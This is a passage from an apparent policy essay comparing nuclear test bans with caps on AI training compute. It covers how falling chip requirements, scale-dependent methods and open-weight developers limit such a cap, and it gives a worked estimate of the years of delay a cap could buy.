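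The most important difference is how efficiently people use the scarce input. A test ban helps keep the bomb expensive, because a new nuclear state needs tests to learn how to build one with much less fissile material. The number of chips needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of g every year, even if the chips themselves do not improve. Chip controls can keep a leading developer's largest training runs out of reach for others, but they cannot keep any fixed level of capability scarce for long unless they tighten as efficiency improves.

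### Whether AI developers need a test to trust a design

A test ban limits advanced weapons mainly by leaving governments unsure whether an untested warhead will work. A state can still stockpile untested warheads if it accepts that risk. A limit on AI training is stricter in this respect, because training is what creates a model. If developers obey the limit, a model that needs more training than the limit allows is never made.

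Below the limit, though, developers can test as much as they like. They can train a model, measure it, correct the method and try again, losing money and time when a run fails. Warhead designers under a complete ban cannot legally test at any yield. AI developers can also learn about large experiments from small ones. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

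Such forecasts can fail when a method behaves differently at scale. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique multiplies efficiency by only 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP but by 4 at 10²⁵, so a developer confined to small runs could easily discard it. If gw is right that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, even a rich and experienced company cannot count on a larger run going well.

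A training cap would keep developers from learning which methods work above it, which is the closest AI comes to a tested design range. A country that broke the treaty might therefore waste its first large run. This barrier is weaker than the nuclear one because AI users demand much less certainty. A government has to trust its warheads in a crisis, when it cannot test them first. An AI model that fails half the time can still be very useful, or very dangerous, if its owner can check the results and run it again.

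### What a cap could still withhold

A fixed cap on training compute can remove the part of AI progress that comes from larger training runs, but it cannot hold capability constant. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI becomes dangerous at the level a 10²⁸ FLOP run would reach with today's methods, and that the largest runs today use 10²⁶ FLOP. Without a treaty, suppose these runs would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate at which additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown since 2024. If better methods improve AI by a factor of g each year, unrestricted developers would improve by 2.5 × g a year, and developers held to 10²⁴ FLOP would improve by g.

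| Value of g | Time to the dangerous level without a cap | Time with a fixed cap of 10²⁴ | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 years | 8.4 years | 6.1 years |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 4 years | 2.6 years |

Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and the calculation leaves out reinforcement learning on older models and computation when a model is used. Still, it shows that a cap could gain several years even if efficiency kept improving, far more than the waiting periods Anthropic has proposed. The delay would be longer if much of g comes from methods that depend on scale.

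The benefit of a training limit depends on whether it covers the developers of open-weight models. Many of the strongest open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, come from China, so an American limit on American companies would not apply to their developers. If the leading companies stopped improving their models and open-weight developers kept their recent pace, the best public models would match the leaders' current capability in roughly four to ten months and then surpass it.

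The limit would also need regular revision, which would require a body with the authority to lower it quickly and a way to detect training runs on ever fewer chips. Slowing efficiency research would make this easier. In the example above, if restrictions on research reduced g from 10 to 2, developers under the cap would need about 13 years to reach the dangerous level instead of 4. No treaty has tried to suppress that much ordinary technical work, and a government might reasonably doubt that such restrictions would work in its own country, let alone in a rival's.

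AI itself could raise g. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Models still in circulation after a halt could do some of that research. If they raised g to 50, the time to reach the dangerous level under the cap would fall to a little over two years. Scher and colleagues accept that such advances could weaken their proposed agreement, although they think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today.
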